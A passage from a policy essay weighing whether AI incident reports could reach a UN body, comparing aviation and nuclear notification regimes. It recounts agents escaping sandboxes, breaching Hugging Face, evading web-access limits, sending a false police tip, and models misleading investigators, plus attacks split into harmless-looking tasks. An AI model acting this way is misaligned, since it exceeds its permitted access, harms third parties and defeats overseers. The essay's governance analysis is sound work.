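| Near misses | Only if a model deceives its developer and materially raises catastrophic risk | As in California | Not under the Act's definition |

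Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors might find an incident that the company missed or thought too minor to report.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, shows how differently these rules work in practice. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but officials in California, the company's home state, said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

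Many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, before any customer was involved. California counts incidents that arise from a company's internal use of its models, and requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The EU's position on a model that a company never sells is less clear. GovAI recommends that every reporting regime cover near misses, as well as training, evaluation and internal use.

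Even a report that gets past these obstacles contains little evidence. Under SB 53, it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether internal use was involved and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The company does not have to attach a transcript or a log. If California forwarded the whole report, the UN might receive only a paragraph. That would be enough to notify the UN of the incident, but other developers would learn very little from it.

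### Whether a report may go abroad

Under California's SB 53, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients includes no foreign government or international body, and the Legislature also exempted the reports from public-records requests. An official who wanted to send one to the United Nations would have no clear authority to do so, although a lawyer could argue that the law doesn't forbid transfers it doesn't mention.

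The US Constitution is a further obstacle for all three states because it bars them from making treaties and requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers. States do sign non-binding arrangements with other governments, for example on climate policy, so a Californian office might informally share lessons with a foreign one. But regularly sending reports to the UN would in practice require federal approval.

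Reports could lawfully reach the UN through the federal government, because SB 53 sets no conditions on what federal officials do with a report once they have it. But the federal government, which has rejected UN governance of AI, would decide whether to send them. California would also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own, if the state designates it. If Congress ever implemented an international reporting duty, companies might therefore not have to run two systems.

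European law is more open to foreign governments, but not obviously to the UN. Article 78 of the AI Act provides for sharing reports with regulators in non-EU countries under confidentiality arrangements, and Britain or Japan could qualify under the existing text. A UN body is not a national regulator and would probably need its own legal basis, so the obstacle here is specific to the UN.

Under current law, other countries might still see the annual summary that California's emergency office must produce from 1 January 2027. It will combine incidents and remove identifying details. The first edition may cover few incidents, since the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

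For now, the sceptics are right that a UN body would receive very little through these laws. Legislators could fix much of this by adding a few words to each list of recipients, but the reform proposals focus on other changes. None of GovAI's seven recommendations concerns passing reports to other governments. *A proposal for an incident regime* (2025) argues for a compulsory system to counter national security threats, and groups frontier AI with civil nuclear power, aviation and some dangerous biological research. A government that collected reports for national security reasons would probably be more reluctant to send them abroad.

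### What most governments know

Few other governments require companies to report AI incidents. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the EU. The Chinese rule, from August 2023, requires companies to report "illegal content", which would not obviously include an escaped agent. China's foreign ministry has since published an action plan that supports sharing information about threats worldwide, though Wei and Heim say how China will do this is uncertain.

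*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a more recent survey by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, supports the same conclusion. It found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed, so seven at most, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers used only public information up to the end of August and warned against reading the results as a ranking. A government with no published procedure may still learn of an incident if a company chooses to report it.

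These findings confirm that most states lack the information, but a reporting system doesn't need every state to have it. Good laws in the United States and China alone would cover a large share of incidents. Other members would mostly read reports and submit one when their own systems were hit. They have the most to gain, because a ministry in Nairobi, for example, has little leverage over a Californian company and might achieve more with a promise from the company's home state.

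### Airlines are private companies too

Private ownership does not by itself keep information from the UN. Many airlines are private companies, and reports of their accidents still reach ICAO, a UN agency.

ICAO works under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and Annex 13 to that convention sets out what happens after a crash. National law requires the airline or its crew to tell the local authorities. The country where the aircraft crashed then notifies the countries of registration, operation, design and manufacture, as well as ICAO unless the aircraft is very light. That country leads the investigation, and the others may send representatives, who can bring the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. The investigators must produce a preliminary report within thirty days and, if possible, a final one within a year. They publish the final report and, for larger aircraft, send ICAO a copy.

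After an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, India led the investigation and published a preliminary report a month later. American investigators took part because Boeing is an American company.

The airline never reports to ICAO. The agency gets its information because states have duties to one another and each has power over the companies in its territory. Other industries have similar arrangements. Among the nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, nuclear power has three reporting systems at the IAEA, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Reporting on pesticides in the United States is part of a network that includes the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

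AI lacks much of what makes Annex 13 work. An airline needs a certificate to fly, so a regulator can ground an airline that hides an accident. American developers need no comparable licence to train or run a model. Annex 13 also requires an investigating authority independent of the aviation regulator, and it limits the purpose of investigations to prevention, leaving blame to the courts.

In March 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for a similar system in AI, with an independent body to receive reports and a safety board to investigate the significant ones. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious near misses. The closest thing so far is METR's investigation for Anthropic, although Anthropic chose its own investigator, which an airline cannot do after a crash. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic commissioned the investigation and gave METR wide access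 to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

Aircraft also carry recorders built to survive a crash, and regulators specify which measurements the recorders must store and for how long. Anthropic evidently keeps enormous numbers of transcripts, but GovAI recommended that the law specify what developers must preserve. A transcript is also much less useful if the company has deleted the model version that produced it.

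Even with better record-keeping, AI incidents would still differ from air crashes in one respect, the location of the evidence. A crashed aircraft and its recorders are in the country where it came down, so that country's investigators can collect them. If an AI agent running in an American data centre breaks into an Australian website, the damage is in Australia but the records are in the United States, so Australia would depend on the United States from the first day of an investigation.

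Aviation's record is patchy. IATA, the airlines' trade association, has complained that states leave many final accident reports unfinished or unpublished. Still, the comparison shows that private ownership does not in itself keep information from a UN agency. The main things AI lacks are national laws and national investigators. Sceptics can fairly say that neither is ready, but a reporting system run by the G7 would need both just as much.

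### Incidents the company has not noticed

Detecting incidents would remain a harder problem even if every country copied aviation's reporting system. A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and an AI incident may leave no evidence as obvious as a plane wreck.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages was a police site with a form for witnesses. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam.

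Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September and shut the test down that day, but took nine more days to tell the police. Anthropic said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. A strict deadline for notifying victims could have removed most of that delay, but not the preceding 72 days, when neither the company nor the police knew what had happened.

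Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the case alongside several others. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The American government therefore had details that the public did not, and a UN body could have got them only from that government or Anthropic.

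Anthropic had also overlooked a more serious case. Its first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, an outside group, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Automated monitoring misses many incidents elsewhere too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

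The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never see an incident involving it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would have no transcript to hand over. Matias and Zhang also warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators might therefore misread an incident even if they had the full record.

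The law can make this worse. California's fifteen-day reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, so a company that searches its records thoroughly takes on duties and bad publicity that a less thorough competitor avoids. GovAI's recommendation to preserve data would at least keep the evidence available for a later search. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Howard-Jones, for example, had to infer from circumstantial traces that the agents scanning UNCTAD's site were OpenAI's.

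Unnoticed incidents are a problem for any reporting system, national or international. They also weaken the argument that a UN body would have to wait for companies to disclose information, because victims sometimes notice an incident first, and they may be in any country. A body open to all states could collect victims' accounts and ask the home state to identify whose agent was responsible, though it would need reliable attribution to get an answer.

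### Reasons to stay silent

A company that does know about an incident has reasons to say nothing, since its report could become evidence in a victim's lawsuit or show competitors how it trains its models. The penalty for not reporting is small by comparison. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

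California's law protects trade secrets in the hope of getting fuller reports. The emergency office must leave them out of its annual summary, and officials must consider them before passing a report to anyone else, so the state has less to share. The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they raise serious dangers with the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who wrote to the Scientific Panel instead would not have that protection under the law.

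Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report. Aviation deals with this by running separate systems. The American regulator has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to airport staff. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, also collects confidential safety reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days.

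Matias and Zhang think New York's AI law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports easier to file. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

A UN body could not offer such protection by itself. It has no fines to waive, and it could not stop a European regulator from opening a case based on a report it had circulated. Its lack of power might still encourage candour, as NASA's does. A 1946 convention also makes documents held by the UN inviolable, so a court could not order the UN to produce a report, but it could order the company to produce its own copy. Unless national law already protected the report, a cautious company would tell the UN only what it was prepared to have used in court.

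## The argument that the United Nations is too slow

Sceptics argue that an incident report sent through the UN would arrive too late to matter. Their argument has three premises: frontier models and agents change within weeks or months, governments take years to negotiate anything, and an incident report soon loses its value. A company could promptly report everything it knows and still help nobody if the report then spent months in an intergovernmental office.

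The UN's own experts share the concern about pace. The Scientific Panel's first report, in July 2026, described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers want reliable data before they act, but the technology has often moved on by the time enough exists. Researchers cited by the Panel say the complexity of the tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every few months (The Next Web, *UN's first global AI science panel*, 2026). Incidents unfold even faster. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and were breaking into Hugging Face by 11 July.

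Slow negotiations in New York are poor evidence of how fast a United Nations office with a duty desk could forward an alert. The time governments need to agree on a reporting system is separate from the time that system needs to pass on a message once it exists, just as a country can spend decades building a telephone network that then connects a call in seconds.

### How long governments take to agree

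The UN took twenty-two months to get from announcing its Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to passing the resolution that set terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Half of that time came after governments had decided to create the two bodies. Fournier-Tombs, in The Global Observatory, called the work up to the resolution "a two-year endeavour". The Panel's first report took another ten months. If the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown about 45-fold in the twenty-two months before the resolution. Neither of the new bodies has a mandate to receive incident reports.

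The Advisory Body's timetable has slipped too. In December 2023 the body allowed thirty-six months, until December 2026, for an emergency response capacity and information-sharing mechanisms, and the UN has neither.

Once the Panel existed, it worked much faster. It published its brief on the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

Sceptics can also point to the far slower negotiation over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2013 governments decided to open talks on these weapons in Geneva. The talks began in 2014, but thirteen years after the decision to hold them there is still no treaty. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and because the talks work by consensus, a single government can hold up all the others.

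The comparison is somewhat unfair to the UN, because rules on autonomous weapons would restrict what armed forces can buy and use, while a notification system would only require governments to send messages. But many of the same governments would have to agree to a notification system, and a reporting treaty that covered military AI could easily meet the same resistance.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

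At least once, governments have agreed on an international reporting duty within months. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. On 21 May, the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to bring together experts to draft a treaty. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted a text by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the convention came into force a month later.

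The disaster made this speed possible. Radiation had crossed borders, and governments all over Europe could measure it. At the IAEA conference in September, Belgium's delegate described a radioactive cloud arriving from 2,000 kilometres away with no organised international exchange of information to explain it. Italy's delegate said there that information about the nature of the accident had come late. The American expert at the drafting talks said that the public urgently wanted the treaty and that failing to compromise would be irresponsible. Even the Soviet Union, which had the most to be embarrassed about, was in favour. A 1986 Soviet message in the IAEA's records welcomed the idea of a provisional notification system before any treaty was ready, "the sooner [...] the better".

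The drafters also had years of earlier work to draw on. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, an article in the IAEA's bulletin, lists guidelines on emergency assistance from 1984 and on reportable events and information exchange from 1985. Neighbouring European countries had been signing agreements on rapid notification since 1977. The guidelines grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which alarmed the public but did no serious harm abroad. Governments took five or six years after that accident to produce voluntary guidelines, but five months after Chernobyl to adopt a binding treaty.

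The negotiators reached agreement quickly by leaving things out. Until the day before the final session, the American expert had instructions to oppose any coverage of nuclear weapons, explicit or implied. The compromise was Article 3, which says that states "may" report accidents the treaty does not otherwise cover. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on scope, because the duty to report would apply only if the state where the accident happened judged that the accident had crossed a border and mattered for safety on the other side. France's expert said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that could endanger their national security. Sweden's expert welcomed obligations that were new to multilateral treaties, but noted that the terms were rather general and that neighbouring states might need their own agreements with precise trigger levels.

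So far, the AI incidents of 2026 look more like Three Mile Island than Chernobyl. They were alarming and specialists studied them closely, but the damage was modest. If nuclear history is a guide, they will lead to voluntary guidelines, and a treaty will come only after something much worse. This is a serious point in the sceptics' favour, because a reporting system created only after a disaster cannot warn of that disaster. It is also a reason to prepare now, since the OECD's common framework for incident reports could help the drafters of an AI treaty much as the 1985 guidelines helped the experts in Vienna.

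An AI treaty would probably take longer to put into practice than the 1986 nuclear treaty. Reactors then belonged to governments or to companies that governments already licensed and inspected, so states could comply as soon as the treaty took effect. For AI, most governments would first have to pass a law requiring companies to report to them. The military exclusion would also be harder to define, because an army and a bank may use the same frontier model, whereas a warhead is easy to tell from a power station.

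### What the Convention requires and how states have used it

The Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it does not wait until harm has occurred. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out the steps:

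1. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith notify" the countries that are or may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and must also notify the IAEA itself. This first message gives the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact place.
2. The IAEA must forthwith inform its member states, the treaty's other parties, any other country that may be affected and the relevant international organisations.
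3. The state must promptly send more detail, such as the cause, the weather and the likely spread of the release, and then keep it up to date.
4. Every state and the IAEA must have a contact point that is available at all times.

The Convention doesn't set a deadline in hours, but it lets a state report only what it knows at the time, including a guess at the cause, so the state can send a warning before an investigation is finished. This would suit AI incidents well, since OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face breach changed over the following weeks.

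The Early Notification Convention has weak enforcement provisions. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins, and the Convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

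The system's hardest test was the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. According to the IAEA (2011), the earthquake struck at 05:46 UTC on 11 March. The IAEA's seismic safety centre raised the alarm, and the emergency system was running by 06:42. Staff reached Japan's official contact point at 07:21. At 08:06, 45 minutes after that first contact and 140 minutes after the earthquake, they posted the first message for governments on a password-protected website. Governments had the message almost a day before the first explosion at the plant. By early June, Japan had sent more than 950 messages.

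This account comes from the agency itself, and the conditions were favourable because a magnitude 9 earthquake is obvious and Japan was willing to cooperate. Japan also supplied its information under Article 3, which is voluntary, so the speed probably owed more to working contact points and years of practice than to legal compulsion. That is encouraging for anyone willing to accept a voluntary system for AI.

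Canales and colleagues' complaint that the IAEA was too slow over Fukushima applies better to other parts of its response. The agency began regular briefings for member states on 14 March, three days after the earthquake. Its Director General reached Tokyo on 17 March, and its first radiation monitoring team started work in Japan the next day. An AI body could likewise forward alerts quickly but send help slowly.

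A case from 2017 went worse. In late September and early October, monitors in at least fourteen European countries detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance not normally present in the air. The IAEA asked all its members for measurements and collected about 400 results. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency circulated the data to governments on 13 October. Computer simulations pointed to the southern Urals in Russia. But *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), reported that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the Convention required the source country to do so. Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group, quotes the IAEA as concluding that it could not identify the location without "factual reporting from a State of the origin of the release".

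The levels were too low to endanger anyone in France, and a government might have argued that the release fell below the Convention's threshold. Even so, the IAEA gathered evidence from across a continent within weeks but had no answer, because the one government that could have given one kept quiet. An AI office that collected complaints about unidentified agents could end up in the same position.

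### Where the delay comes from

The time between an AI incident and a warning to other governments has four parts:

**Total delay = detection + the company's decision + national handling + international relay**

Detection lasts from the start of the incident until the company realises what its system has done. The company then decides whether to report, a national authority reviews the report, and an international body passes it on.

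These parts can be unequal, as they were in the scans of UNCTADstat. By Riley's dates, the agents began scanning on 13 April 2026 and stopped 67 days later, on 19 June. Howard-Jones published the findings 99 days after that, on 26 September, and the press picked them up the next day, 167 days after the scans began. No UN reporting office took part, so none of that delay came from the UN.

Estimating what a reporting system would have changed requires some assumptions. One is that OpenAI discovered the scans in mid-August, when it found the Australian intrusions in its records, since nobody has published the actual date. Another is that the law required a report, although existing laws probably would not have, because the scans caused no recorded harm.

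| Stage | Fast system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 13 April to 15 August | 124 days | 124 days |
| Company's decision | 3 days (New York's deadline) | 15 days (California's usual deadline) |
| National handling | 1 day (the World Health Organization's 24-hour rule for governments) | 14 days (assumed) |
| International relay | Under an hour (the IAEA in 2011) | 42 days (assumed) |
| Total | 128 days | 195 days |
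| Warning reaches governments | 19 August | 25 October |

The fast system's warning arrives 39 days before the newspaper reports, and the slow system's arrives four weeks after them. A badly run UN office could therefore delay a warning until it was no longer useful, and the sceptics are right to worry about that. But detection accounts for 97 per cent of the delay in the fast system and almost two-thirds in the slow one. If OpenAI learned of the scans only from Howard-Jones, detection took up to 166 days and the other stages hardly matter.

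Even the fast warning would have come two months after the last scan. It could have helped other organisations search their logs, but it could not have stopped any of the scans, and a quicker relay at the UN, the G7 or anywhere else would not have changed that.

The UN's present bodies would do worse than the slow system in the table. The Global Dialogue meets once a year, and its first session opened on 6 July 2026. If the next one is also in July, a government with something to share in late August 2026 would have to wait more than ten months. The objection is correct about these institutions, which governments did not design to carry warnings. The Early Notification Convention avoids the problem by letting a state contact the affected countries directly, so nobody in immediate danger has to wait for the agency.

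A UN body might also help detect incidents sooner. UNCTADstat limited 82 of the agents' requests for arriving too fast, so its defences were responding during the scanning. One site had little reason to raise an alarm over 82 requests, but an office that received reports of similar traffic from several sites might have spotted a pattern.

News of one incident has already helped people find others. Howard-Jones started looking for incidents after reading a report by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and OpenAI searched its old training runs because of the Hugging Face breach. Ordinary publication was enough in both cases, so a UN system would speed up detection only if it circulated information that companies and governments do not already publish.

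### How long a report stays useful

How quickly a report loses its value depends on what its readers want to do with it. A warning that agents were breaking into Hugging Face would have been most useful during the break-in, between 11 and 13 July. It would have stayed somewhat useful for a few more weeks to other companies whose login details the agents might have found. Reports used for emergency coordination are useful for the same short time. A ministry deciding whether to act needs a severity rating within days, but the rating stays useful for years to anyone counting serious incidents.

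The lessons from an incident stay useful much longer than a warning about it. The Scientific Panel published its brief in September, far too late to warn anybody about the breach. But whichever model was involved, developers running hacking tests still needed to know that agents can escape through the service that supplies their software, and that training can inadvertently reward agents for getting around obstacles.

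The sceptics' best example is a report about a model that its developer has already replaced. Airliners of the same design fly for decades, so the final report on a crash is still relevant a year later. A frontier AI developer may release several models in a year, so a report that took as long would describe a system that few customers still used. The report's figures on how often the model misbehaved would be out of date, as would any advice about instructions that no longer had the same effect.

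Much of the report could still be useful. Developers reuse test environments and training methods, so a weakness in either can affect the next model. Old models also stay in service. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, had been on the market since October 2025. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

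These differences are a reason to require two kinds of report with separate deadlines. A short warning should go out within hours of discovery, even if it is incomplete. An account of causes can take weeks or a few months, but probably should not take the year allowed in aviation.

### Deciding which incidents need a fast warning

If companies sent every case of a misbehaving agent to a UN duty desk, its staff would soon struggle to spot the urgent ones. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for sorting incidents. They label incidents that need international coordination "escalate" and those that need only shared information or outside help "alert", and they discard the rest.

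| Result | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Escalate at once | A model helps someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone steals its weights; or its developer loses control of it. Nobody has to prove harm |
| Escalate | Harm reaches Level 4 ("Severe") or Level 5 ("Catastrophic") on a five-level scale and is spreading across borders |
| Alert | A near miss reveals a weakness that affects other systems or countries, or the incident matters across borders without being severe |
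| Discard | AI was not a cause, existing rules exclude the subject (military use, for example), or the incident meets none of the other thresholds |

Two other criteria can change the result. Assessors judge incidents with the same root cause together, so many small harms can add up to a severe one. They separately consider whether permanent damage in one country will affect others.

The rule for escalating at once would save the most time. Gomez and colleagues based it on the WHO's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must report even if there is only one case. They think the rule is justified when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For instance, a developer might see its model help a user with a weapon but never find out whether the user built it.

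They also want thresholds that are measurable in practice. They criticise California's SB 53 for setting thresholds so high (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) that moderately severe incidents fall below them. They prefer the thresholds in DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms. These include 100,000 affected clients, disruption lasting more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and losses above €100,000.

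Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten documented incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for a sudden, serious event, such as a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on critical infrastructure. They worked less well for harm that builds up gradually. The researchers report that sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots qualified for escalation once they assessed many small cases together. This is hard to reconcile with their report that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. The sample was small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. They did not measure how long each decision would take.

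They discarded an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a real emergency, confirmation might take weeks, and an office that insisted on it could dismiss a warning while the plot was still under way.

Gomez and colleagues assessed the rules as they stood in April 2026, before the OpenAI incidents became public. By their thresholds, the UNCTADstat scans would probably have merited an alert at most. The Hugging Face case looks more serious. By 6 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service, which could reasonably count as losing control of them, and the attack on Hugging Face began five days later. The classification is uncertain, though, because the researchers filed one of their ten test cases under loss of control but rated it only an alert. In that case, an agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting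 its code.

Any such criteria depend on the people who see an incident first. These people usually work for the developer, which Gomez and colleagues say has the least incentive to report. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

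## The argument that incident details are too dangerous to circulate

A warning that explains how an incident happened can help someone repeat it. Sceptics argue that any useful report contains hazardous detail, such as an attack technique, a step towards a biological weapon or a gap in a company's defences. The UN's 193 member states include rivals of whichever country sends the report, and any member might leak it. If the sender removes the dangerous parts, the sceptics say, nobody can learn anything from the rest.

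In October 2023, dozens of cybersecurity specialists made a similar argument in an open letter against part of a draft EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft gave manufacturers 24 hours to tell government agencies about software flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The signatories warned that many agencies would then hold a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers would want to steal. The EU kept the deadline but allowed the national authority that receives a report to delay sharing it with other countries for security reasons.

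The claim that useful reports contain hazardous detail is true of only some incidents. Wei and Heim distinguish security flaws, which are risky to share, from safety hazards, which others need to hear about in order to learn. OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles is a safety lesson of little use to a criminal. The login details and system flaws that the same agents used against Hugging Face would be riskier to share. The IAEA's safety guide on learning from past events, *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, leaves out security, mainly because some of that information may be confidential. AI incidents are harder to sort because a single one can involve both kinds of failure.

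The sceptics are right that a full report would be dangerous, at least for cyberattacks and biological misuse. But their argument holds only if a report that left out the dangerous details would not be worth sending.

### An invented attack, field by field

Suppose a criminal group pays for access to a frontier model and uses it as an agent to attack hospitals, dividing the attack into small tasks that each look harmless. The agent gets into the appointment systems of three hospitals in different countries through a flaw in software they all use. The systems go down for two days. The developer notices four days later and closes the group's accounts.

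| Field | What the report would contain | Sensitivity | Needed for notification? | Needed for pooled learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Attack on 3–5 March, discovery on 9 March | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| System type | A general-purpose model with agent tools, sold online | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Harm | Appointment systems down for two days, no deaths | Neither | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | The developer checked each request separately and never the whole series | Commercially sensitive | No | Yes |
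| Failed safeguard | The version and settings of the filter against cyberattacks | Hazardous and commercially sensitive | No | Only the kind of filter |
| Method | The exact instructions, and the flaw in the hospitals' software | Hazardous | Only the software's name and what to disconnect | Usually only the general technique |
| Fix | The developer now checks whole sessions, and the software's maker has issued an update | Neither | Yes | Yes |
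| Affected parties | The names of the hospitals | Hazardous until they install the update | Only for the hospitals and their governments | Only the sector |

Three of the eight fields contain hazardous detail, and a notification needs very little of it. A health ministry in Jakarta could act on two sentences saying that an AI agent is breaking into hospitals through a named program, and that hospitals should install the update or disconnect the program. Attackers could still use this warning, because they can compare the program's old and new versions to work out what the update fixed. Software makers publish updates anyway, because withholding them would leave customers exposed.

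The warning is harder to write if no update exists yet, because naming the program would point attackers to an unpatched flaw. The sender might have to tell hospitals privately or give everyone else only a vague description.

Raters could also judge the attack's severity without knowing the method. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, none of which requires the attacker's instructions, and they tested the criteria on documented cases rather than secret files.

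Learning from pooled reports requires more detail, and the most valuable field is the cause. If a report said that a developer's safeguards had checked requests one at a time, other developers could immediately check whether theirs do the same. A criminal could infer from the same report that splitting an attack into small requests might work, but that technique is already public. In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese-linked attackers had used Claude Code for espionage by posing as a security firm running authorised tests and breaking the work into small tasks. It did not publish the exact instructions they used.

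OpenAI has also published reports on the misuse of its models since 2024. If companies can describe attacks publicly, they can describe them to a UN office. But some security researchers complained that Anthropic's account left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to search their own systems for the same intruder. A hospital's security team would have found little it could use in the account, though developers could learn from it. Those traces generally help defenders more than attackers, so the company could have shared more of them at modest risk.

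The cause is also the part of an incident report that a company would most like to keep private, because it fears lawsuits and competitors. The company could claim that the cause is too dangerous to disclose, and a UN office without access to the evidence could hardly dispute this. Any exemption for dangerous information therefore needs somebody who can check such claims, probably a national authority.

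Real reports would be messier than this one. Facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. For example, if a report gives the country and the sector, and a small country has only one large hospital, readers could identify the hospital. The sender would have to make one of those two details less specific.

### When the method is the lesson

Developers can learn very little from some incidents unless the report includes the method. A "jailbreak" is a way of wording a request that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, and researchers have found wordings that work on several companies' models. If other developers are told only that an unusual request got past the safeguards, they don't know what to test.

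Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes a compulsory scheme through which such a method might reach the people who need it. Before releasing a model, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if it had harmed nobody, and the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours. The first notice would briefly describe the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the company's response.

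The agency could investigate later, with access to records and the model. In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The company calls the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid. Twenty days after the report, investigators obtain the attacker's complete exchanges with the model and identify a new jailbreak. They look for other requests that would get past the same filter and turn them into a set of tests. Every developer must then run those tests before releasing a model.

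The early notice in this example contains no jailbreak, and the grid operator doesn't need one to protect its staff. The dangerous material goes later to a few developers who can use it. A foreign government would gain little from a copy unless it tested models itself or had developers of its own to protect. A developer in a country outside the scheme would not learn from the incident, and its models might stay vulnerable.

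Biology is a harder case. If a model gets a beginner past a step that usually defeats beginners, anyone who reads a report naming that step learns what to ask. Developers might need that detail to train models to refuse, and companies that make DNA to order might need it to screen their customers. Most health ministries would not need it, although they might urgently need to know that somebody was trying. In cases like this the sceptics are largely right about pooled learning. Sending the method to 193 governments would add a lot of risk for the sake of a few dozen legitimate users, and those users would learn almost nothing from a version without it.

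Details of an incident involving an open-weight model may never become safe to publish. The details of an ordinary software flaw become much less dangerous once most users have installed a fix. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter for all its customers at once, though Wei and Heim caution that AI safety failures are probabilistic and that fixing them in the model is harder than fixing a software flaw. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one and can often remove its safeguards with some extra training. A method that works on the old copy may therefore keep working for years.

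Short warnings matter more for open-weight models. If the developer cannot stop the misuse, potential targets have to protect themselves, and they can do so only if someone tells them about it. Ortega leaves these models out of the proposal, suggesting only that whoever hosts one might be the one to report.

### How people report software flaws

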